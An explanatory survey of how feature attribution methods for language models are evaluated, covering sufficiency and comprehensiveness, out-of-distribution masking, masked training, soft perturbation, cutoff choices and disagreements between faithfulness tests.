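In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when a tester removes words and a single trained model's output changes, the removal caused the change. They therefore reject the usual complaint that strange inputs leave the cause in doubt. They object to such inputs because people take an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on unfamiliar inputs it may reflect something else.

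They give the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a tester replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text, and compares the two outputs. The training data never contained the placeholder, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Those accidents then affect every importance score.

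Hase and colleagues tested a remedy on BERT, an older language model that learned by filling in masked words. They trained some copies normally and others on a mixture of full texts and texts with most words masked at random. The table shows sufficiency on sentence pairs, measured in percentage points of lost confidence, so lower is better. Random search tries many random selections and keeps the one with the best score. Anchors looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction.

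| Method | Normal training | Training with masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

With normal training, random search found fragments that made the model more confident than the full text did. After the model was trained to handle missing words, random search's best fragments lowered its confidence by 15 points. Many of the fragments that seemed sufficient had probably worked only because the normally trained model behaved arbitrarily on them. Anchors also beat LIME on the first model but lost to it on the second. Random search's sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets, so the size of this effect depends on the task.

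### Evidence chosen by people

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured the sufficiency of words that human annotators had marked as evidence, using six datasets and four kinds of model. On five of the datasets, the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, than for much simpler models, although RoBERTa was generally the most accurate.

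A low score here doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, because the model may have relied on words that the annotators didn't mark. But some individual results are clearly misleading. One dataset is for detecting personal attacks in comments, and its annotators mark nothing when there is no attack. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one.", the empty selection scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency. The model predicts "no attack" when it receives no text, so keeping nothing preserved the prediction.

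Carton and colleagues correct for this with the null difference, the confidence the model loses when it receives an empty input. On their scale, where higher is better, the corrected score simplifies to

corrected sufficiency = 1 − (confidence lost on the kept words) / (confidence lost on the empty input)

They limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model's confidence in "no attack" is 0.99 on a full comment, 0.95 on the kept words and 0.94 on an empty input. The uncorrected sufficiency is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, which looks excellent. The corrected value is only 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.20, because the kept words raise confidence by just 0.01 over the empty input.

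This correction resembles the floor and ceiling for a judge, but it differs from prompt to prompt, so it can change the ranking of attribution methods. It also magnifies noise when the model is almost as confident on the empty input as on the full prompt, and a tester should report how many prompts have this problem. An empty input reveals only some defaults. The model that outputs "basketball" after any name may give that word almost no probability without a prompt, but a high probability once the prompt includes "sport". To find that default, a tester needs to try changed names or random selections of words.

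Even with a correct default, it is unclear what a good value means. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, studied human-marked evidence on six datasets with four small models, two that fill in masked words and two that predict the next token. They expected evidence with low values on ERASER's scale to be informative, so that training models to pay attention to it would help. They found no reliable relationship of that kind. Texts with high values, where the models did worst on the marked words without their context, tended to be the ones that the models classified correctly.

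Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the removed context, and propose calling it "contextual impact". In one of their examples, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made a positive label more likely than the whole sentence did, so the rest of the sentence made that label less likely. A sufficiency value near zero can mean that the context contained nothing important, or that its evidence for and against the label cancelled out.

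Part of the link between contextual impact and correct predictions may be arithmetic. The worked example uses the probability of the correct label. If removing the context lowers this probability by 0.8, it was at least 0.8 on the full text, so the model was right. If removing the context raises it by 0.8, it was at most 0.2 on the full text, so with two labels the model was wrong. "Contextual impact" is still a useful name for the subtraction. The arithmetic matters less when comparing attribution methods on the same prompts and model, because the score on the full text is then the same for every method.

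### How to raise the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer can improve both ERASER scores while leaving the classifier's predictions and explanations on normal texts unchanged. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a trained classifier and an attribution method. For every training text, make one version with only the top 10 percent of tokens and another with those tokens removed.
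2. Train a second network, the case detector, to recognise full texts and both shortened versions. For the shortened ones, it also learns to identify the label that the classifier had predicted.
3. When the detector recognises a full text, pass it to the original classifier.
4. When it recognises the kept tokens for a label, give that label a probability of 1.
5. When it recognises a text without those tokens, give that label a probability of 0.

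Step 4 gives the best possible sufficiency and step 5 the best possible comprehensiveness. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both measures. If the classifier's confidence on the full text is c, sufficiency is at most 1 − c and comprehensiveness at most c, so their sum cannot exceed 1. The table shows this sum before and after adding the detector, on film reviews and on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

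| Explanation | Reviews, before | Reviews, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

On average, the sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on the reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on the questions. Random words with the detector scored far above LIME without it. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness, which rose by about 0.6 on both datasets, while sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on the reviews and 0.20 on the questions. The published results for random words are identical on the two datasets, which may be a copying error. The averages are similar without them (0.21 to 0.79 on the reviews and 0.08 to 0.91 on the questions).

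This matters even if nobody cheats. A classifier's behaviour on full texts barely constrains its behaviour on fragments, and the scores depend heavily on how it behaves on fragments. An ordinary model can respond oddly to fragments by accident, and a tester would then credit or blame the attribution method. An independent judge avoids this particular problem because the explained model never reads the kept words.

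### Deleting, masking or rewriting the missing words

A tester can reduce the strangeness by removing words differently. Deletion closes the gaps, so the remaining words change position. Masking puts a placeholder in each gap. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the full text but blocks the model's attention to the removed tokens, so every token keeps its position. Soft masking, as Huang and Chan describe it, randomly blanks parts of each token's embedding according to the token's score.

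Hase and colleagues compared five removal techniques by applying each to the same random tokens and measuring how accurate BERT and RoBERTa remained. Accuracy stayed highest when tokens were replaced with mask tokens or attention to them was blocked. Deleting tokens left accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than blocking attention, and setting their embeddings to zero left it up to 10.5 points lower than using mask tokens. It isn't surprising that mask tokens did well, because both models were pretrained on text containing them.

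That advice does not apply to models that predict the next token. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) removed between 10 and 50 percent of the top-ranked tokens from film-review sentences. They called an altered sentence out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 percent of the original sentences. The table compares an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B with a version fine-tuned for the task. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three editor models.

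| Treatment of the top-ranked tokens | Off-the-shelf model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Hidden from attention | 63–81% | 0% |
| Rewritten by an editor model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

For the off-the-shelf model, mask tokens were the worst option shown. The fine-tuned model's low figures mean only that the altered sentences were no longer unusual for it, which could also be true of a model that answers fragments with unjustified confidence.

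These results help explain why studies seem to disagree about whether the removal method matters. Kamp and colleagues found that deletion and masking gave similar sufficiency scores, but all their models were fine-tuned for the task. *ICE* (2026), which tests language models with several ways of removing text, found gaps of up to 44 percentage points between them. In 18 of 56 English configurations that used deletion, the attributions did worse than random ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* advises comparing attribution methods only when text is removed in the same way. Using the same removal technique makes a comparison fair but doesn't show that the technique is good, so a careful tester would report results from at least two.

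The last row of the table is Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own proposal. An editor model rewrites the 10 percent of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, so that the sentence stays fluent but should get a different label. If the explained model's answer doesn't change, the editor rewrites 20 percent, and so on up to 50 percent. An attribution method does well if few tokens need rewriting. When gradient sizes ranked the tokens, the editor had to rewrite about 34 percent of them on the fine-tuned model, compared with 45 percent when tokens were chosen at random. The gap was much smaller on the off-the-shelf model, at 41 percent compared with 45.

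Rewriting largely solves the problem of strange text, but it shows which words can change the answer when they are replaced, which is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency. The editor can also exploit a shortcut in the explained model, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification. *ICE* notes that filling the gaps with plausible words may also preserve some of the evidence that the tester meant to remove.

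### Training the model to expect missing words

The more thorough remedy is to make masked text familiar to the model by training on it. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, this improved accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal techniques. It reduced accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points. Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to a model that predicts the next token by training GPT-2 further on incomplete text.

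Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the training to every level of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text in the other half. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa generally kept its normal performance, though it needed about twice as many passes through the data. They also tested statistically whether the model's internal activity was similar on masked and familiar texts. Only the models with masked training passed consistently.

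When every word is masked, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common label. Normally trained models did worse than that, while models trained with masking matched it.

Both remedies produce a new model, so testing the retrained copy doesn't explain a model that a company has already released without such training. The training may also change which words the model relies on, because it rewards the model for finding an answer in whatever text is left. Madsen and colleagues did not compare faithfulness with and without masked training, since they consider the measurement invalid without it.

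Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this position into a general rule. An attribution counts as faithful only if it meets two conditions. Under "agreement", the scores must predict what happens when somebody changes the input:

|observed change in the answer's score − change predicted by the attribution| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. "Validity" requires the change to be of a kind that the model encountered in training. Deleting words from an ordinary language model's prompt would normally fail this condition, whatever the result.

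Their example is Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters. It is trained to restore masked tokens, so it can handle masked inputs without retraining. Its average benchmark results are within roughly 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The rule is therefore practical for developers building a new model, but it rules out most tests of the models that people already use.

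An attribution can be wrong even when the masking is valid. In the earlier prompt about the Tokyo Olympics, occlusion gives low scores to all four useful words because the evidence is redundant. The sum of those scores predicts almost no change if all four words are removed, but the model would probably stop giving the answer. A good test should reveal this failure of agreement.

Familiar masks can also bring back the problem of prior knowledge. A model that has learned to restore missing words may infer the sport from "LeBron" among a row of masks, much as the judge does, even if the model relied on "plays the sport of" when given the full prompt.

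### Choosing between the two readers

For a developer who wants to know what a model relied on, it is better to give the kept tokens back to that model than to a separate judge. This keeps the judge's own knowledge out of the result, but strange fragments and default guesses can still distort it. The results therefore need to be compared with those from an empty input, random words, and a second way of removing text. Masked training reduces the problem of strange fragments, but only if the model was trained that way before the test.

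A separate judge avoids most of the problems with fragments and is unaffected by the explained model's odd behaviour on short inputs. But it may still infer the answer from words that the explained model didn't use, so it is suitable only for measuring plausibility.

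## How does the number of kept tokens distort comparisons between methods?

The tester has to decide how many tokens to keep, whichever model reads them. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave their judge the top-ranked half of the words in every prompt. This is fair within a single prompt because every method keeps the same number of words. Problems arise when prompts differ in length, when the tester relies on one cutoff, or when the attribution scores determine how much text remains.

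### Half of a short prompt and half of a long one

Keeping half of the words leaves four words of the basketball prompt but 1,000 words of a 2,000-word document, and a judge could answer many questions from 1,000 badly chosen words. Suppose the judge needs only one copy of a certain name, and the document contains five. A random half of the words includes at least one copy 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), so no attribution method could do much better than chance. A random 5 percent includes a copy only 23 percent of the time, so a good method could do much better than chance.

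Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tested the diagnosticity of sufficiency and comprehensiveness in text classifiers, meaning how often these measures rate a real attribution above a random one. On two datasets with average text lengths of 18 and 36, diagnosticity rose as they selected more tokens, then fell because the random selections had begun to contain enough information. On longer reading-comprehension texts, both measures gave higher values at 30 percent of the tokens than at 20, but diagnosticity was lower, so choosing the cutoff with the higher values would have produced a less informative test.

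The cutoff can also favour some methods over others. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared six methods on sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens. When every method selected the same number of tokens, LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients had the highest agreement with other methods and with human annotators on most measures. Kamp and colleagues then set the number separately for each method and text, by counting the tokens that scored above both neighbours and above the text's average. The three methods then lost their advantage, mainly because Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient improved.

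That rule is reasonable for deciding how many words to highlight, but it would be unfair in a judge test. It selected an average of 7.3 tokens for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for SHAP, so the judge would see about 60 percent more text for Integrated Gradients.

### When two curves cross

A retention curve shows the judge's success rate at every share of kept words. The numbers below are invented.

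| Share of words kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Method B | 5% | 15% | 45% | 75% | 85% | 90% |

Suppose method A finds one very useful word early and then adds little, while method B needs more words but eventually selects better evidence. A would score 30 points higher than B if a tester kept 20 percent of the words, but 20 points lower if the tester kept 60 percent.

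The usual way to avoid choosing a cutoff is to report the area under the curve, which is the curve's average height. With straight lines between the points, A and B both have an area of 53.5 percent. This hides their main difference, which is that A is better for short explanations and B for long ones.

Averaging over a few cutoffs has a similar problem. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) follows ERASER in using cutoffs of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. Four of the five are at or below 20 percent, so the average favours methods that do well at low cutoffs. On the invented curves, A would average 29 percent and B 20 percent, even though the areas under the two curves are equal.

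Changing the cutoff doesn't always change how methods rank. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) tested explanations by how much they helped a second model learn to imitate the model being explained. Attention ranked first and Integrated Gradients second at every share of tokens tried. A tester has to try several cutoffs to find out whether a ranking is this stable.

Areas are also hard to compare across explained models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest areas any ranking could achieve depend on the model. A method could therefore have a larger area on one model than on another without ranking the tokens any better. The paper proposes normalising the area by those limits, which takes a lot of computation.

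### Counting tokens or words

"Top 50 percent" can mean different amounts of text for the same prompt, depending on whether words or tokens are counted. The basketball prompt has seven words but eight tokens, because "LeBron" is split into "Le" and "Bron", with invented scores of 0.16 and 0.14. The top four words are "LeBron", "sport", "James" and "plays". The top four tokens are "sport", "James", "Le" and "Bron", which make only three words. A token limit penalises a method for selecting a name that the model splits into many tokens, because each one counts towards the limit.

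Researchers handle fragments in different ways. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the highest score among its fragments, while Ghasemi Madani and colleagues add the scores. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) ranks the fragments, then extends the selection to neighbouring ones. Including the neighbours gives the kept text some context and, in the removal test, prevents a leftover fragment from revealing the word.

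A tester can correct for such differences by matching the number of tokens each method keeps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares three types of explanation, including interactions between single tokens and interactions between longer spans. These types cover different amounts of text, so the paper adjusts the token counts and gives the random baseline the same average number of tokens as the span explanations.

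### Soft perturbation

Zhao and Aletras proposed a test that needs no cutoff between kept and deleted tokens. Their method, soft perturbation, randomly sets parts of each token's embedding to zero. The token's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping each part, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its embedding and a token with a score of 0.1 keeps about 10%. A second version of the input uses one minus the score as the probability, so it mostly removes what the first version keeps.

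Zhao and Aletras compared the model's probability for the original label before and after the change. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the test to models that generate text. They found that the probability of one particular token, out of a whole vocabulary, was too sensitive, and often fell by almost its entire original value. They therefore compared the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

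H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √(Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √qᵥ)²)

Here pᵥ and qᵥ are the probabilities of token v under the two sets of predictions. The distance is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no possible token in common. Let H₀ be the distance between the predictions on the full prompt and on an input of all zeros. Let H_keep and H_remove be the distances from the full prompt to the two perturbed versions. Then

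Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher scores are better for both. In the following invented example, the model chooses between "basketball" and one other token.

| Input | Probability of "basketball" | Distance from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.90 | 0 |
| All zeros | 0.10 | 0.632 |
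| Important parts kept | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Important parts removed | 0.20 | 0.541 |

Soft-NS is (0.632 − 0.325)/0.632 = 0.49, and Soft-NC is 0.541/0.632 = 0.86. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because a damaged prompt may shift the predictions more than an empty one.

Papers differ on what the random mask covers. Zhao and Aletras draw a separate random value for every number in an embedding, so a token with a score of 0.7 loses about 30 percent of its numbers. Huang and Chan draw one random value for the whole token, so the same token is kept whole 70 percent of the time and set to all zeros otherwise. The expected amount of retained text is the same, but the first version partly degrades every token, while the second removes some completely. Because the second is closer to ordinary deletion and its problem of out-of-distribution fragments, results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

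### The scores decide how much text remains

Soft perturbation removes the choice of k, but the attribution method now determines how much text the model receives. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of their scores, and the expected share is the average score. A method could therefore give every token a score of 1. The "kept" version would be the full prompt and the "removed" version would be all zeros, so Soft-NS and Soft-NC would both equal 1, even though the scores would not show which tokens mattered.

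The way a tester scales the scores can also change the result. If four tokens have raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, dividing the scores by their sum gives an average of 0.25, so one token is kept on average. Dividing them by the largest score gives an average of 0.5, so two are kept on average. Zhao and Shan's own attribution method ends by making the scores add up to 1, so without rescaling it would keep the equivalent of one token however long the prompt was.

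Huang and Chan measured this effect in 2026 on film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Among the methods below, value zeroing blanks a token's internal representation and measures what changes, saliency uses the plain gradient, and Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients and attention.

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
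| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores kept ten times as many words as value zeroing and had a higher Soft-NS than all six established methods. The Soft-NS ranking largely follows the number of words kept, so Grad-ELLM's first place is suspect, as Huang and Chan recognise.

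The bias also casts doubt on the original evidence for soft perturbation. Zhao and Aletras reported an average diagnosticity of 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.462 for soft sufficiency, compared with 0.394 and 0.349 for the ordinary versions. If ties are rare, random guessing would score about 0.5, so only soft comprehensiveness did better than guessing, and only slightly. Some of the improvement could also come from real and random attributions keeping different amounts of text. In one news article, Integrated Gradients gave all the words similar scores and reached 0.962 on soft sufficiency and 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness, while random attributions reached 0.315 and 0.003. Attribution scores close to 1 for every word would produce this result.

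Researchers still use the original measures. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) ranks methods by them, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used them to evaluate NOISER's faithfulness. On the factual prompts, NOISER averaged 1.81 and the next-best method, Input×Gradient, averaged 0.59. Each figure is the sum of the logarithms of each measure's ratio to a random baseline. Dividing by the baseline doesn't remove the bias, because the baseline is the same for every method. NOISER's scores may be on a larger scale than the other methods' scores, which would inflate its result. But larger scores should raise Soft-NS as well as Soft-NC, and NOISER's Soft-NS was below occlusion's on five of the six models. Scale therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

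### Giving every method the same amount of text

Huang and Chan's correction raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Because the scores are between 0 and 1, a power above 1 lowers them and a power below 1 raises them, but their order stays the same. The table shows the correction applied to two invented sets of four scores, with a target of π = 0.425.

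| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Average | Expected words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, original | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Method A, α = 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.425 | 1.7 |
| Method B, original | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Method B, α = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.425 | 1.7 |

Before the correction, method A kept more than twice as much text as method B. Afterwards both keep 1.7 words on average, so any difference in their results must come from how they distribute the scores. Huang and Chan call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC. They compute both measures at shares from 5 to 95 percent, averaging over 15 random masks at each share, and report the area under the curve.

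The correction cancels any earlier squaring or cubing of the scores, because α adjusts to compensate, but it doesn't cancel multiplication by a constant. If method A's original scores were half as large, the same target would need α ≈ 0.69, and the corrected scores would be about 0.57, 0.53, 0.33 and 0.27. The first word's chance of being kept would drop from 81 to 57 percent, even though the words' relative importance was the same. A tester therefore still has to scale every method's scores in the same way before applying the correction.

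### Results after the correction

On the IMDb reviews, value zeroing rose from last place on Soft-NS to second, behind attention, while random scores fell from second place to last. The next table gives average areas over five datasets, two of which involve open-ended generation. Its last column, calculated from the published results, leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

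| Method | π-Soft-NS, Llama 8B | π-Soft-NS, Mistral 7B | π-Soft-NC, Llama 8B | π-Soft-NC, Llama 8B, without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.549 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.542 |
| Saliency | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.543 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.568 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.567 |
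| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.476 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.502 |

No method is clearly best on sufficiency. Seven methods score within 0.018 of one another on Llama and within 0.013 on Mistral. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention ranks first.

Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness for all three models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its lead depends on BoolQ, where the areas range from 1.6 to 2.4 and outweigh those from the other datasets. Value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT all have better averages when BoolQ is excluded. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses by picking the number that did best on these same measures.

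Huang and Chan also report that attribution methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remains, which the areas do not show. In their example curves for single-sentence film reviews, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency when 50 to 65 percent of the text remained. On comprehensiveness, some did so from about 60 percent upwards.

They offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, so even the right words are of little use alone, or the methods may rank the wrong words highest. Their ranking test is evidence against the second explanation, at least in its strong form. They added words in ranked order, 5 percent at a time, and recorded how often the model's label differed from its original one. On Llama, the label differed 14 to 17 percent of the time for every method except ReAGent, and 21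 percent of the time for random rankings, averaged over all steps and three classification datasets. The rankings therefore contain some information, though an average over all steps doesn't show how good the first few words are.

The random mask may also contribute to the distortion. To keep 10 percent of the text with method A's four scores, α must be about 11. The top word is then kept in only 31 percent of samples, and no word is kept in 63 percent. Longer texts will rarely end up empty, but at a low target the mask can still remove a top-ranked word that an ordinary cutoff would always keep.

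Huang and Chan acknowledge that partly blanked inputs may still differ from natural text, even when every method keeps the same amount. They also say that their measures suit methods that spread scores over many words, such as Grad-ELLM, and that these methods may do worse when only the order of the top few words matters.

### What this implies for keeping exactly half the words

The judge test fixes the number of kept words, so the answerability rate does not have the bias that Huang and Chan found. But a cutoff of one half is close to the point where attribution methods began to beat random scores in their experiments. If the judge test behaves similarly, the published rates may be a poor measure of how well the methods choose the first one or two words, and the methods could rank differently if compared on those words alone.

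This is an inference from a different kind of test, in which Huang and Chan masked embeddings at random and fed the result back to the model being explained. The judge instead reads whole words and can fill in what is missing. On short factual prompts, a name and one other word may be enough, so good methods could be distinguishable from random ones with well under half of the words kept.

Measuring the whole curve would settle the question, and it is feasible on prompts this short. A seven-word prompt has only six sizes below the full text. If every prompt had seven words, testing every size for ten methods and six models would take about 287,000 judge calls, compared with 47,900 for the published experiment. Comparing each method with random selections of the same size would then show where, if anywhere, it does better than chance.

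## What should be concluded when evaluation tests rank the methods differently?

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on the same factual prompts, and their faithfulness and answerability tests rank the methods differently. NOISER, their own method, has by far the highest faithfulness score. Occlusion has the highest answerability rate but ranks sixth on faithfulness.

The faithfulness score is the sum of a sufficiency part and a comprehensiveness part. On each part, 0 means that a method does no better than random scores. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from each model's published results.

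| Method | Answerability rate | Faithfulness (sum) | Sufficiency part | Comprehensiveness part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| NOISER | 45% | 1.81 | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Last-layer attention | 31% | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Input×Gradient | 31% | 0.59 | −0.11 | 0.70 |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 22% | 0.48 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
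| Integrated Gradients | 20% | 0.48 | −0.20 | 0.68 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 18% | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Attention rollout | 15% | −0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 |

NOISER's summed score is 1.35 higher than occlusion's, and 1.31 of that difference comes from comprehensiveness. The imbalance is greatest on Gemma 2 9B, where NOISER scores 2.20 for comprehensiveness and −0.02 for sufficiency. If the logarithms are natural, its comprehensiveness there was about nine times that of the random baseline, and its sufficiency was slightly below the baseline's.

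The answerability rate ranks the methods much as sufficiency does. Across the ten methods, its rank correlation is about 0.75 with sufficiency but only about 0.1 with comprehensiveness, where 1 means that two lists have the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. NOISER has higher sufficiency than occlusion only on Qwen2 0.5B, which is also the only model on which it has the higher answerability rate. Ten methods are too few for a precise correlation, and the gap in sufficiency between NOISER and occlusion is tiny on two models. But the pattern makes sense, because answerability and sufficiency both test the top-ranked words on their own, whereas comprehensiveness tests what happens when they are removed.

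The conflict is also limited to one dataset, since Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report answerability rates only for the factual prompts. Occlusion came second to NOISER on summed faithfulness on both LongRA and WikiBio, a set of Wikipedia biographies that the models had to continue. The LongRA averages may be unreliable, because eight of the ten methods have the same published scores on both Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.

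### Does occlusion gain from resembling the test?

Occlusion scores a word by removing it, and the answerability test also works by removal, dropping the low-scoring half of the words, so it may miss errors in occlusion's scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) raises a similar concern about methods that score whole passages of a prompt. The usual tests of those methods remove passages too, so a method can rank well even when its scores are distorted. For example, if a passage supports an answer the model already knows, removing it changes little. The passage then gets a score near zero, and a test based on removal won't reveal the problem.

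The answerability rates only partly support the idea that deleting words helps a method. LIME also deletes words and has the third-highest rate, but NOISER has a higher rate than LIME without deleting any. The test also removes half the words at once, while occlusion removes one word from an otherwise complete prompt. A different model then judges the result, so an odd reaction by the explained model to a missing word helps occlusion only if the judge needs the same word.

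NOISER has a similar advantage on the other test, because it adds noise to embeddings and the soft faithfulness measures blank out parts of embeddings. Yet its sufficiency is barely above occlusion's, even though the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures use the same kind of masking. Resemblance to the test therefore explains at most part of either method's lead.

To measure how much occlusion's success depends on deleting words, a tester could score each word by replacing it with a plausible alternative, as Zhao and Shan's ReAGent does, and then run the same answerability test. If the rate stayed near 51 percent, occlusion's success would not depend on deletion.

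### When two tests rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define this kind of conflict precisely in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two tests F and F′ are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score, some input and some pair of explanations e and e′ of the same output, F ranks e above e′ and F′ ranks e′ above e. One such case is enough, so the definition doesn't indicate how often two tests disagree in practice.

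The proof that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations differently uses an invented model with four features, each present or absent. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Each explanation selects two features.

| Features selected | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
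| 2 and 3 | 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 5 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 1 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 6 | 20 − 6 = 14 |

Features 2 and 3 are best on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 are best on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't erratic, and both measurements are free of error.

The bottom row is relevant to occlusion, which would select features 1 and 2 because removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. That selection is the worst of the three on both measures. Feature 1 matters a lot when all the others are present, but features 1 and 2 have almost no effect by themselves. A method that works by removal can therefore do badly on tests that also work by removal.

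Occlusion would do best on a third test, infidelity, which measures how well attribution scores predict the change in the model's score when someone alters the input. If each alteration removes a single feature, occlusion's mean squared error is 0, compared with 25.5 and 28 for the attributions that Shanklin and colleagues use for the other two rows. Each of the three tests therefore ranks a different method first on the same simple model.

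### What the tests have in common

Shanklin and colleagues describe each of eight published tests as a set of comparisons between the original input and altered inputs, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a rule for combining the assessments. The table covers five of the eight.

| Test | Altered inputs | A good response | How the test combines results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
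| Comprehensiveness | The selected features removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Deletion curve | More and more top-ranked features altered | The score falls quickly | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes | The score changes as the attribution predicts | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size replaced | Larger falls go with larger attribution totals | Correlation |

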